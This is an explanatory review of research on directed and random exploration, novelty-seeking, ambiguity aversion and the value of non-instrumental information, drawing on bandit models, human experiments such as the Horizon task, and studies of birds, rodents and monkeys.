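# Directed exploration, neophobia and ambiguity aversion in human and animal decision-making

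## Uncertainty, novelty, risk and the value of trying something unknown

An unfamiliar object may provide an animal with food or kill it. People face a milder version of this problem when they consider a restaurant, job or medicine they have not tried. Research on such choices has found that people and animals often pick an option because they know little about it, which psychologists call directed exploration. But they also avoid new things (neophobia) and bets whose odds they do not know (ambiguity aversion).

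Exploring something new and avoiding it both make sense. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, call novelty a "double-edged sword" because it can bring untapped resources or a predator. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, timed how long 1,439 birds of 136 species took to touch familiar food, with and without a strange object present. A bird that holds back is safer if the object is dangerous, but the same habit makes it miss out on new foods and nesting sites.

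Most of the theory of exploration developed around cases in which a bad choice leads to a small loss and the chooser can try again.

### The bandit problem

The standard model of that gentler case is the multi-armed bandit. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 while thinking about medical trials, where it seemed cruel to keep assigning patients blindly to a drug that looked less and less effective. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush ran mice through a T-shaped maze, where a mouse had to turn left or right without knowing which end held food. In the human version, players chose between two levers on a machine, which was called a "two-armed bandit" after "one-armed bandit", the old slang for a slot machine.

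In each of a fixed number of rounds, the learner picks one option (an "arm") and sees only that arm's reward. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible over all the rounds.

In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, a player has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever paid $0, $10, $0, $0 and $10, an average of $4. The right lever paid $10 and then nothing four times, an average of $2. Sticking with the left lever exploits what the player already believes. Pulling the right lever explores. It will probably earn about $2 less per pull, but five pulls are weak evidence, and the right lever may actually be better. This is the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Wang and Wilson (2026) point out in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* that calculating the best possible policy is intractable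 in most cases. People, animals and engineers therefore have to use simpler rules.

### Adding or subtracting something for uncertainty

One simple rule gives every option a score and favours the highest:

score = Q + b × (estimation uncertainty)

Here Q is the learner's current estimate of the option's average reward. Estimation uncertainty is how imprecise that estimate is, measured for instance by the spread of values the learner still considers possible. The weight b sets the size and direction of this uncertainty's effect.

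Suppose a diner rates a favourite restaurant at 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a newly opened one at 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.30. The diner adds b times the uncertainty to each rating and chooses the restaurant with the higher score. If b is 0, the favourite scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. If b is 1, the new restaurant scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.65. If b is −1, the favourite scores higher again, by 0.55 to 0.20. The diner's opinion of the food is the same in all three cases, and the diner chooses the new restaurant whenever b is above 0.4.

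A positive b makes the second term an exploration bonus and produces directed exploration. Computer scientists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating each uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. The best-known algorithm of this type is the upper confidence bound rule, in which an option's bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times it has been tried, so four times as many tries halve the bonus. Psychologists have adopted the formula to describe how people choose. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, for example, uses a weighted sum of this kind and estimates the weight from participants' choices.

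In the formula, b can also be negative. In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) described one model that adds estimation uncertainty to an option's value and another that subtracts it. They linked the bonus to a motive to learn about the unknown, which may open up new rewards, and the penalty to a motive to avoid the unknown because it may be dangerous. In *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011) had analyzed people's choices on a six-armed bandit whose odds changed without warning, and found that a penalty fitted those choices better than a bonus.

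The sign of b can even change within one task. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026), in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, found that people usually sampled the option they knew less about but preferred the better-known one when they were very unsure of both, on roughly a fifth of trials. Participants could lose nothing by sampling, and the researchers propose that they avoided uncertainty to save mental effort. A negative b fitted to someone's choices therefore describes their behaviour, and fear is only one possible cause.

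### Exploring by chance

A learner can also end up trying unlikely options without aiming at them. The usual model is the softmax rule, which turns scores into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(score of i / τ) ÷ sum over all options j of exp(score of j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. If b is zero, the two restaurants score 0.6 and 0.5. At a temperature of 0.01, the diner almost always goes to the favourite. At 0.1 the favourite gets 73% of the visits, and at 1 it gets 52%, which is close to tossing a coin. This variability is called random exploration. It leads the diner to a familiar restaurant with a score of 0.5 as often as to an unknown one with the same score, whereas a bonus would favour the unknown one. Thompson sampling is related to both methods. The learner draws one plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the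 highest draw, so uncertainty widens the range of options it might choose.

The variability that a model leaves unexplained may seem random only because the model has missed a cause. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids a restaurant after seeing a former partner walk in. A scientist who didn't know about the partner would attribute the switch to noise. To measure how much of the variability has hidden causes like this, they gave participants the same choice twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. A hidden but consistent response to what was on the screen would produce the same answer both times. They found that such responses accounted for at least 14% of the variability, so up to 86% may be truly random.

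### Risk, ambiguity, estimation uncertainty and novelty

So far, "unknown" has meant several different things. One is risk, which is variation in outcomes whose probabilities the chooser knows. If a café tosses a coin to decide whether a regular customer gets a free croissant, a customer who has eaten the croissant a hundred times knows the odds and the prize, but not how today's toss will land, and more experience will not reduce that risk.

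Changing one part of the example at a time shows how ambiguity, estimation uncertainty and novelty differ. If the barista gives up the coin and hands over the croissant whenever one is left from the morning, and the customer has no idea how often that happens, the customer faces ambiguity. The prize is still familiar, but the odds themselves are uncertain. If the coin returns and the prize is an almond tart that the customer has seen on the counter every day for years but never tasted, the customer faces estimation uncertainty. They know the odds are even but have only a rough idea how much they would enjoy the tart, and a bite or two would reduce that uncertainty. If the coin stays and the baker shapes the usual croissant dough into a star, the customer faces novelty, because they know the odds and the taste and only the look is new.

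Ambiguity and estimation uncertainty overlap, because someone who does not know the odds of a bet usually does not know its value either. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts treat the two terms as synonyms, which suits their task because players knew the size of every possible win and loss and had to learn only the probabilities. The terms differ when the chooser gets a single bet and no chance to learn from it, as with Daniel Ellsberg's urns of coloured balls. The odds are still unknown, but learning them has no later use.

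Novelty and uncertainty are easy to confuse because nearly everything new is also uncertain, but uncertain things are not always new. In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the example of buying a familiar toy for somebody else. The buyer knows the toy but may have little idea whether the other person will like it.

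One experiment separated novelty from uncertainty using a game played by 122 people aged 8 to 27. In each of ten rounds, a different creature hid coins in three places. After the first round, two of the places were familiar and one was new, but every creature had its own favourite spots, so the familiar places were as uncertain as the new one at the start of a round. When two places looked about equally rewarding, players chose the more novel one 58.7% of the time and the more uncertain one 46.2% of the time. These are modest departures from 50%, and the dislike of uncertainty was absent in the children and grew with age. Still, the same group of players tended to seek novelty and avoid uncertainty. An experiment that presents a person or an animal with something new changes both novelty and uncertainty, so it cannot show which of them the subject is responding to.

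### What a first try is worth

In a small enough problem, we can calculate exactly how large an exploration bonus should be. In one such problem, a known option pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. An unknown option also pays 1 or nothing, but its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

With a single choice, both options have an expected value of 0.5, because the unknown option, averaged over all its possible rates, also has a 50% chance of paying 1. A chooser who dislikes unknown odds can therefore avoid them without lowering the expected payoff.

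With two choices, the chooser can use the first to learn something for the second. One success makes high success rates more credible, and one failure makes low ones more credible. For a uniform starting belief, the updated estimate is (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2), the same rule by which Nussenbaum and colleagues computed the expected value of each hiding place. One success therefore raises the estimate to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. After a success the chooser should stay with the unknown option, now worth 2/3. After a failure the chooser should go back to the known one, worth 1/2. Success and failure on the first try are equally likely, so the expected total is

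0.5 + (0.5 × 2/3) + (0.5 × 1/2) = 1.083

Taking the known option twice gives 1.0. The difference, 0.083, is the value of the information, and it comes entirely from being able to change the second choice after seeing the first result. Someone who had to commit to both choices in advance would expect 1.0 from any combination. Saving the unknown option for last also gives 1.0, because there is no later choice in which to use what was learned.

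The same calculation for three choices doubles the gain:

| Choices | Known option every time | Unknown option first | Value of the information | Success rate a known option needs to match the unknown one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.083 | 0.083 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.500 | 1.667 | 0.167 | 0.591 |

The last column gives the ideal bonus, which is zero with one choice left, 0.056 with two and 0.091 with three. With two choices left, for example, the unknown option should be treated as if it paid 0.556 rather than its average of 0.5. No single value of b can be right for all three rows, even though they start with the same uncertainty. In Wang and Wilson's restaurant example, someone leaving town tomorrow will probably go back to the place they love, while someone staying for a while has more reason to try the new one.

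### Why optimism corrects itself, and when it cannot

The formula allows a learner to be far too optimistic, but in an ordinary bandit this does surprisingly little harm, because the learner tries the option it overrates and lowers its estimate when the results are disappointing. A learner that underrates an option doesn't try it, so it gets no results that would correct the estimate.

A numerical example shows how much more a pessimist can lose than an optimist. Suppose the known option again yields a reward of 1 half the time. An optimist starts out as confident in an unknown option as if it had won nine times in ten, when its true rate is three in ten. If the optimist updates this estimate by counting wins and losses, it falls to 0.5 after about twenty tries. Each try loses 0.2 on average compared with the known option, for a total of about 4. A pessimist starts out as if another option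 had won once in ten, when its true rate is nine in ten. The pessimist never tries it and so never discovers the error, losing an average of 0.4 per round, or 40 after a hundred rounds. The upper confidence bound rule uses this asymmetry to guarantee that its total shortfall against always choosing the best option grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

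Psychologists call the pessimist's trap the hot stove effect. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) looked for it using two identical bags of coloured balls. Participants first saw twelve draws from one bag and four from the other, which was meant to make one bag seem better, and then drew freely. They showed no lasting bias when draws could only win points or win nothing, but when draws could only lose points or change nothing, both their choices and their later estimates showed signs of one. Mistaken beliefs may therefore last longer when people are trying to avoid something bad, though this inference relies on comparing two separate experiments.

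Optimism about unknown options is an advantage only if the learner can choose again after a mistake. Lattimore and Szepesvári state that in the bandit problems they study, today's decision does not affect the choices and rewards available tomorrow. The 0.083 in the two-choice example also depends on this condition, since the second choice must remain open after a failed first try. The condition fails when a mistake causes death or ruin. Plaut (2025) observes in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

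Without some such condition, the theory provides no good general guidance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to lasting paradise or lasting disaster, so the learner risks a lasting loss whether it tries the action or avoids it. Most existing guarantees avoid the dilemma by assuming that good performance later can offset any error. Some do so by measuring the learner's performance only against what is still possible from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell is performing optimally, because all its actions there are equally bad.

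## Evidence that people and animals seek out uncertain options

It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they add a bonus for uncertainty, because they keep returning to options that have given good results. Suppose a diner has eaten eighteen times at one restaurant and twice at another, where both meals were dull. The diner now knows less about the second restaurant and also rates it lower. Returning to the first could reflect liking the food or avoiding the unknown, while returning to the second could reflect curiosity or carelessness. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, describe the same problem in bandit experiments. Players sample the better arm more often, so an arm's estimated value and its uncertainty become correlated.

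### The Horizon task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, avoided this problem by controlling what people learned before they could choose. Their Horizon task consists of many games, each with two slot machines whose average payouts stay fixed throughout the game. The experimenter picks the machine for each of the first four plays. In some games the player tries each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The player then chooses freely, once in short games and six times in long ones.

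Researchers usually analyse only the first free choice. Before then, the player has had no chance to favour the better machine, so the less familiar machine is as likely to look good as bad. It is also more informative, because another play doubles the evidence about it but would add only a third to the evidence about the other machine. The player can use that information in the five choices that remain in a long game, but has no use for it in a short one.

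A simple model of the first free choice is:

preference for the right-hand machine = difference in average payout + A × difference in information + side bias + noise

The difference in information is +1 if the player has seen one play of the right-hand machine and three of the left-hand one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 after two plays of each. A is therefore an exploration bonus measured in points. Suppose the right-hand machine paid 60 on its only play and the left-hand one has averaged 64. A player with an A of 0 leans left by 4 points, and a player with an A of 10 leans right by 6. The spread of the noise measures random exploration.

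Wilson and colleagues found that players sought more information and chose more variably in games where they had six choices to make than in games where they had one. Wang and Wilson replicated both results in 2026 with 65 people, who played more than 150 games each on average. These players picked the less familiar machine more often in the six-choice games (t = 6.92). Here t is the average change divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 rarely arise by chance.

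That frequency alone could be misleading, because someone who avoids the less familiar machine in short games may choose more carelessly in long ones. Carelessness moves their choices towards an even split, so they choose that machine more often. The fitted bonus separates the two effects, and Wang and Wilson found that it rose as well (t = 5.35). Solopchuk and Dayan (2025), in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, tested 250 people in two online experiments, and the bonus was clearly higher in the long games both times (t = 9.49 and 7.47).

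*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that using the short games as a baseline for the long ones controls for each person's general liking or disliking of ambiguity. Someone who strongly avoids unfamiliar machines in short games but only mildly avoids them in long ones would therefore count as a directed explorer. The Horizon task provides good evidence that people value information more when they can use it, as the calculation for two and three choices recommends, but much weaker evidence that they like uncertainty.

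Few players seem to plan their exploration consciously. When Solopchuk and Dayan asked 100 of their participants to describe their strategies, only 6 mentioned anything like seeking information. Players who chose the lesser-known machine over one with a higher average payout also rated their confidence in their total winnings no higher than their confidence in the next payout, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

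The stakes in these games are small. In *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors*, each play earned between 1 and 100 points, and the two machines' averages differed by 4 to 30. A bad choice earned fewer points but never lost any, and all 35 players received $20 regardless of their score. Solopchuk and Dayan paid players by the hour, plus a fixed bonus of £1. To encourage exploration, they counted the points from a free choice only if the chosen machine gave more than the other one.

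### The restless bandit and the habit of repeating a choice

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues looked for an uncertainty bonus eight years before the Horizon task and found none (*Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, 2006). Fourteen people chose repeatedly among four slot machines to earn points they could exchange for money. Each machine's average payout drifted independently from trial to trial, so psychologists call this task the restless bandit.

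The researchers compared three rules for choosing between the machines. The first picks the best-looking machine, apart from an occasional random choice. The second, softmax, is less likely to pick a machine the worse it looks. The third is softmax with a bonus for uncertainty. Softmax fitted the players' choices much better than the first rule, and the best-fitting bonus was negligible. Yet 11 of the 14 players said they had sometimes tried different machines to work out which was currently paying most.

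Badre, Doll and colleagues (2012), in *Rostrolateral prefrontal cortex and individual differences in uncertainty-driven exploration*, suggest that the drifting payouts may have hidden an uncertainty bonus. The players in the 2006 experiment behaved as if payouts changed so fast that only the latest result mattered. A player who believes this is almost equally uncertain about every machine except the last one played, so the bonus would be nearly the same for all the others.

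Habit can also hide an uncertainty bonus. People tend to repeat their last choice whatever it paid, and in a restless bandit the machine they just played is usually the one they know best. If a model has no term for repetition, this habit looks like a dislike of uncertainty and can cancel out a real bonus. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, a model that included repetition, directed exploration and random exploration best fitted the choices of 31 men in a four-armed restless bandit. Witte and colleagues left repetition out of their restless-bandit model, which may help explain why the same people appeared to avoid uncertainty in that task but seek it in the Horizon task and a two-armed bandit.

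Evidence for an exploration bonus can remain unclear even when models account for repeated choices. In *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task*, Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025) reanalysed the choices of 39 men and 100 online participants. In their task, a first choice leads to one of two further pairs of options, with a probability of 70% or 30%, and the payoffs of those options drift over time. The best-fitting model included both an exploration bonus and a tendency to repeat choices from several trials back. The bonus was reliably positive, but a model with only the tendency to repeat choices described the data about equally well.

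The bonus in that model was also much cruder than a calculation of uncertainty. For each of the four final options, it counted how many of the other three the player had tried since last choosing it. When payoffs drift, an option becomes more uncertain the longer a player neglects it, so someone keeping this rough tally would behave much like someone tracking how imprecise each estimate was. In some tasks, directed exploration may be nothing more than a preference for options the player hasn't tried recently.

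### Relative and total uncertainty

Frank, Doll and colleagues (2009) found directed exploration in a task whose payoffs did not drift (*Prefrontal and striatal dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in exploration and exploitation*). A clock hand makes one turn in five seconds, and the player presses a button to stop it and win points. Depending on the condition, early presses earn more points on average, late presses earn more, or timing makes no difference. Players gradually moved towards the better timing, but they also made large jumps between trials, some of them towards the timing they knew less about.

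People differed a great deal. When Badre and colleagues ran the clock task with 15 people, 8 had a positive bonus. In those 8, the jumps correlated with the difference in uncertainty between fast and slow responses (0.36 on average), but not in the other 7 (−0.02). The main model did not allow a negative bonus, so it could not distinguish people who ignored uncertainty from people who avoided it. In versions that did allow one, adding uncertainty still improved the fit for the 8 but not for the other 7.

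Frank and colleagues linked the differences to COMT, a gene that affects dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. *Role of dopamine D2 receptors in optimizing choice strategy* reports that people with the variant associated with higher dopamine function explored uncertain options more, but that mice lacking one type of dopamine receptor also explored them more than normal mice. In the study of 31 men, a drug that the body turns into dopamine reduced directed exploration. Dopamine seems to affect exploration, but these results do not show that more dopamine consistently leads to more of it.

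In 2018, Samuel Gershman found both directed and random exploration in a two-armed bandit task. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* reports that directed exploration in his study depended on relative uncertainty (how much more uncertain one arm was than the other), while random exploration depended on the total uncertainty of both arms.

Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm and chooses the arm with the higher draw, shows why the distinction matters. Suppose arm A looks 2 points better than arm B, and the player's beliefs about each arm's value follow a bell curve. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the player chooses A 92% of the time. If both have a standard deviation of 4, the player chooses A only 64% of the time. The player's choices are more variable in the second case, but a bonus for the more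 uncertain arm would not affect them in either case, because the two arms are equally uncertain.

If the standard deviations are instead 2 for A and about 5.3 for B, the total uncertainty (the square root of the sum of their squares) is the same as when both were 4, so Thompson sampling still chooses A 64% of the time. But a player who adds the full standard deviation to each estimate raises B's by about 3.3 points more than A's, which outweighs A's 2-point lead. Experimenters can therefore test for a bonus by checking whether players shift towards the more uncertain arm when total uncertainty stays the same.

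Brain stimulation also provides evidence that the two kinds of exploration are distinct. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* found that magnetically stimulating an area at the front of the brain before people played the Horizon task affected their information seeking but not the variability of their choices.

Random exploration is more than carelessness if people vary their choices when variation is useful. In Wang and Wilson's pairs of repeated games, a player who picks the worse-looking machine 20% of the time purely by chance should choose differently in 32% of the pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). In every condition, the actual rate of disagreement was above zero but below the rate predicted by pure chance, and it was higher in long games, where variation is more useful, than in short ones.

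Both the random part and the part that depended on the screen grew with the number of choices left, roughly in proportion. Wang and Wilson suggest that a common mechanism may increase both when exploration becomes more valuable. A more mundane possibility is that players take less care over the first of six choices because they can make up for a mistake in the other five.

Most real decisions involve too many options to try them all. In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) had people earn points by clicking tiles on grids of up to 121 tiles, with far fewer clicks than tiles. Neighbouring tiles gave similar numbers of points, so people could expect the tiles around a good one to be good too. The model that best predicted their clicks estimated the value of each untried tile from the tiles they had seen, then added a bonus for uncertainty,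 which grew with distance from the tiles they had tried.

### Novelty as a rival explanation

An apparent preference for uncertainty may instead be a preference for novelty. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best matched people's choices gave new pictures a higher starting value than pictures they had seen before. Jeffrey Cockburn and colleagues designed a bandit task to separate novelty from uncertainty. In Nussenbaum and colleagues' hiding game, which was based on that task, players tended to choose novel places and avoid uncertain ones.

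In *The Effect of Reward Magnitude on Different Types of Exploration*, Shimomura and Morita (2024) gave 200 people a version of that task. It has 30 blocks of 20 choices, and in each block three of the five pictures are familiar and two are new. The odds change between blocks, as they did between creatures in the hiding game. Shimomura and Morita told players their bonus would depend on their winnings, but paid everyone the same 646 yen.

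According to Shimomura and Morita's summary of Cockburn's results, new pictures attracted players throughout the game, while the effect of uncertainty depended on how much of the game was left. Towards the end, uncertainty discouraged exploration. Novelty also weakened the effect of uncertainty. A constant preference for novelty cannot easily explain the results of the Horizon task, because the less familiar machine is just as new in a short game as in a long one.

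### Exploration freed from reward

Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026), in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*, studied how people explore when choosing an informative option does not mean giving up a reward. Participants drew coloured shapes from two options, each of which gave mostly blue or mostly orange. In one condition, every draw of a target colour earned a reward. In another, participants drew freely and then had to say which colour went with an option, and only that answer counted. Each round lasted 8, 12, 16 or 20 draws, and participants did not know which.

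The best strategy in the question condition is to draw from whichever option is more uncertain, since the question may come at any time. Participants favoured the more uncertain option only from about the seventh draw. Before that, they drew several times in a row from one option and then switched to the other. The pattern appeared in 27 people and again in a second group of 27.

The early repetition resembles Abir and colleagues' finding that people who were very unsure of two options preferred the one they knew better. It may be easier to learn about one option at a time. A model that scores each draw by its uncertainty alone would classify these early choices as avoidance, although the participants were gathering information and had nothing to fear from either option.

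When each draw could earn a reward, participants settled on the option that seemed to give the target colour and showed no sign of being attracted to uncertainty. In a third condition, participants had to find an option of a particular colour but named it only at the end. The early repetition was weaker in this condition, even though the reward still came later. Learning what an option will be worth therefore seems to change how people explore before they can collect a reward.

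### Birds, rodents and monkeys

*Test of optimal sampling by foraging great tits* (Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor, 1978) was one of the first tests of optimal exploration in animals. Birds could feed at two places, where hopping on a perch produced food with different probabilities. A hop at the worse place wasted a little time and effort. The birds sampled both places and then settled on the better one, and they settled sooner when the difference was larger. This is close to optimal foraging, but a bird could also do it by learning gradually from its successes, without giving a bonus to the place it knew less about.

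Versions of the Horizon task test animals more directly. Rats running a spatial version used directed exploration, but the number of choices left had the opposite effect on them from the one it has on humans. In *Task and model*, Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023) describe a version in which monkeys see four samples from two options and then make either one choice or four. The monkeys relied less on expected value when they had four choices, but the effect of uncertainty on their choices did not change. This looks more like random exploration than the human pattern.

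Monkeys readily try new options. Costa, Mitz and Averbeck (2019), in *Subcortical substrates of explore-exploit decisions in primates*, let monkeys choose among three pictures that gave juice with different probabilities, and occasionally replaced one with a picture they had never seen. The monkeys tended to try the new picture, risking only some juice, and then return to it or drop it depending on how often it gave juice. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* found a similar shift from exploring to exploiting when people met new options, and notes that earlier recordings from the amygdala and striatum of monkeys had revealed signals matching the value of exploration. But a new picture is both novel and uncertain, and unlike Cockburn's task, these experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

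Foraging animals can also return to poor food sources more often than the payoffs seem to justify. *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains* (Shahidi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that many species do this when a source refills unpredictably. An earlier model explained this behavior in macaques as a way to notice when a poor source had improved.

Shahidi and colleagues let four male macaques search a room containing 81 to 108 small piles of woodchips. A cluster of 21 piles hid food, and nothing on the surface showed where it was. Over 22 sessions, the monkeys needed about six searches on average to find their first filled pile, and they found 42% to 100% of the filled piles in each session. They mostly moved to nearby piles but sometimes went much farther.

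Finding food made a monkey's next step shorter, which makes sense when food comes in clusters. But the monkeys kept visiting other parts of the room instead of settling into a tight local search. Shahidi and colleagues take this as a sign that the animals kept exploring while they collected food. The paths alone cannot show that the monkeys gave uncertain areas extra value, because a random search with occasional long steps would also carry a monkey into unsearched areas. Exploring also had little downside, since each monkey foraged alone in a room without obstacles, the worst result of a search was an empty pile, and the session ended when the monkey lost interest.

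## Seeking information that cannot change the outcome

Players in the Horizon task can use what they learn to make better choices later. People and animals also seek information they cannot use. Benjamin Hayden, who studies curiosity in monkeys, gave the University of Rochester the example of two lottery tickets. The buyer can scratch one right away but has to wait for a drawing after the evening news to learn the result of the other, and both tickets pay out at the same time. Psychologists call the early result non-instrumental information because it cannot change what the buyer will receive.

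In standard decision theory, as in the two-choice bandit problem, information is worth only what it adds to the expected payoff by improving a later choice. Suppose a lottery ticket wins $10 half the time, so it is worth $5 on average. If a shop refunded $4 for any ticket, someone who saw the results early could keep the winners and return the losers, for an average of $7 per ticket, so the early result would be worth $2. Without the refund, the ticket holder has no choice to make and averages $5 with or without the early result. The early result is then worth nothing, and paying any amount for it lowers the expected payoff.

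### Paying for early news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered two macaques advance information about a reward they could not change. A monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later received a large or small drink of water. Both sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One colour led to a symbol that revealed the size of the drink, and the other led to a meaningless symbol. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

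The monkeys might have used the warning to get their mouths ready and enjoy the water more, so in a second version the researchers showed an informative symbol before the water on every trial. The monkeys could now prepare either way, and chose only whether to find out immediately or later. They still preferred to find out immediately, and they switched colours when the researchers swapped the colours' meanings. Dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information, and their response to information was stronger in the monkey that was keener on finding out early.

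Those monkeys gave up nothing for the information. In 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin measured how much water monkeys would give up for it by varying the amount at stake in two gambles. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys accepted up to 25% less water to learn immediately whether they had won, and they were more curious when the stakes were higher. Mice also give up some of their reward for information they cannot use, and they choose it more often the longer they have to wait for a drink, as Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports in *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*.

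Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, compared people and monkeys in nearly the same game. The 565 human players chose between gambles, each with four possible payouts. A gamble's colour showed whether the player would see which payout they had won. Players chose the informative gamble 69% of the time and gave up about 1 cent per choice for the information, or 17% of the average expected payout. The four monkeys played for juice, and one of them gave up 16%.

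News was worth more when the payout was more uncertain, as measured by standard deviation rather than Shannon entropy, the usual measure of information. For example, suppose one gamble pays 0 or 10 cents with equal chances, and another pays 0 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 10 a quarter of the time. The second has higher entropy (1.5 bits against 1) because it has more possible results, but a lower standard deviation (about 3.5 cents against 5) because its payouts tend to fall closer to the average. For pairs like this, both people and monkeys put more value on news about the first kind of gamble.

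Most of the people disliked variable payouts and most of the monkeys liked them, but both species valued learning the result early more when payouts varied more. A person can therefore value a gamble less because its result is uncertain and still pay to learn the result sooner.

Uncertainty explains only part of what people paid. They gave up 1.06 cents for news about uncertain payouts and 0.72 cents for news about payouts that were already certain. The researchers suggest that some players wanted confirmation that the money was coming. The effect of uncertainty was statistically clear in all four monkeys but in only about 12% of the people.

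People also differ in what they want to know in advance. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) let 257 people ask in advance about one of two prizes, both of which counted towards their income. Some people's requests depended more on how uncertain a prize was, while other people's depended more on how much it was likely to be worth.

### Pigeons that choose less food

Birds will pay far more than monkeys do. In a procedure that Thomas Zentall and collaborators developed with pigeons, the bird chooses between two options and then sees a coloured light for ten seconds before food does or doesn't arrive. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* gives these contingencies:

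| Option | Colour that follows | How often it follows | Chance of food after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Red | 20% | 100% |
| Informative | Blue | 80% | 0% |
| Uninformative | Green | 20% | 50% |
| Uninformative | Yellow | 80% | 50% |

Pigeons prefer the informative option even though it yields an average of 20 meals per hundred choices and the other yields 50. In *Inhibition and paradoxical choice*, every bird came to choose the poorer option more than 70% of the time. Pigeons sometimes even choose an option that gives food half the time over one that gives food every time. Kendall first showed this in 1974, according to *When Good News Leads to Bad Choices*.

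The signals cause this preference. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds broadly followed the odds when no signals showed the results, and earned 91.5 food rewards on average. With signals, they earned 51.2.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found an even stronger preference in six starlings, which chose the 20% option 99.9% of the time. The birds kept choosing it when the researchers cut its chance of food to 10%, even though they lost 80% of the food they could have had. At 5% they still chose it about three-quarters of the time, though they varied more, and they stopped choosing it only when it never gave food.

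The starlings had understood the signals. When they could choose directly between the colours, they took the one that guaranteed food over an uncertain one at least 82% of the time, and less than 6% of the time they took the one that ruled food out.

### Relief from uncertainty or attraction to good news

Perhaps ending uncertainty is rewarding in itself, as food is. This would explain why macaques want information sooner and give up more for it when there is more to find out. It explains the pigeons' choices less well, because an option that gives food 20% of the time leaves less to find out than one that gives food half the time. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, also point out that pigeons make no effort to produce a signal that appears only when no food is coming, even though it would resolve the uncertainty just as well, since its absence would mean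 food.

Pigeons may simply like the red light. A signal that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in its own right, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. If red attracts a pigeon strongly and blue hardly puts it off, the bird will keep choosing the option that sometimes produces red, whether or not it cares about uncertainty.

To test this idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the colour that signalled food for one group of starlings. The key went dark before food and showed a colour only when no food was coming. At first these birds preferred the richer option, but after a few sessions they chose the informative one 97.7% of the time. This counts against the idea that starlings need a coloured signal of food to prefer the informative option, although the dark key always came before food and could have become attractive itself.

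Studies of other species do not settle the matter. Ajuwon and colleagues report that rats prefer the informative option even without a conspicuous signal for food. Goldfish learn what the signals mean but still show no preference, so learning to associate a signal with food is not always enough to produce one. Both motives can also operate in the same animal. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) reports signs of each in monkeys that were free to search for cues about rewards.

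### Enjoying the wait

Good news also lets people look forward to what is coming. Economists call this pleasure savouring, and its unpleasant counterpart dread. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, proposed that surprise strengthens both:

value of a signal = value of the reward + w × pleasure of anticipating it

w = baseline + c × size of the surprise

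The surprise is the difference between the reward the signal predicts and the reward the animal expected just before it, and c sets how much this difference matters. The model needs this second line because, for a monkey with an even chance of a large drink, savouring the drink fully on half the trials would otherwise give the same average as savouring it half as much on every trial.

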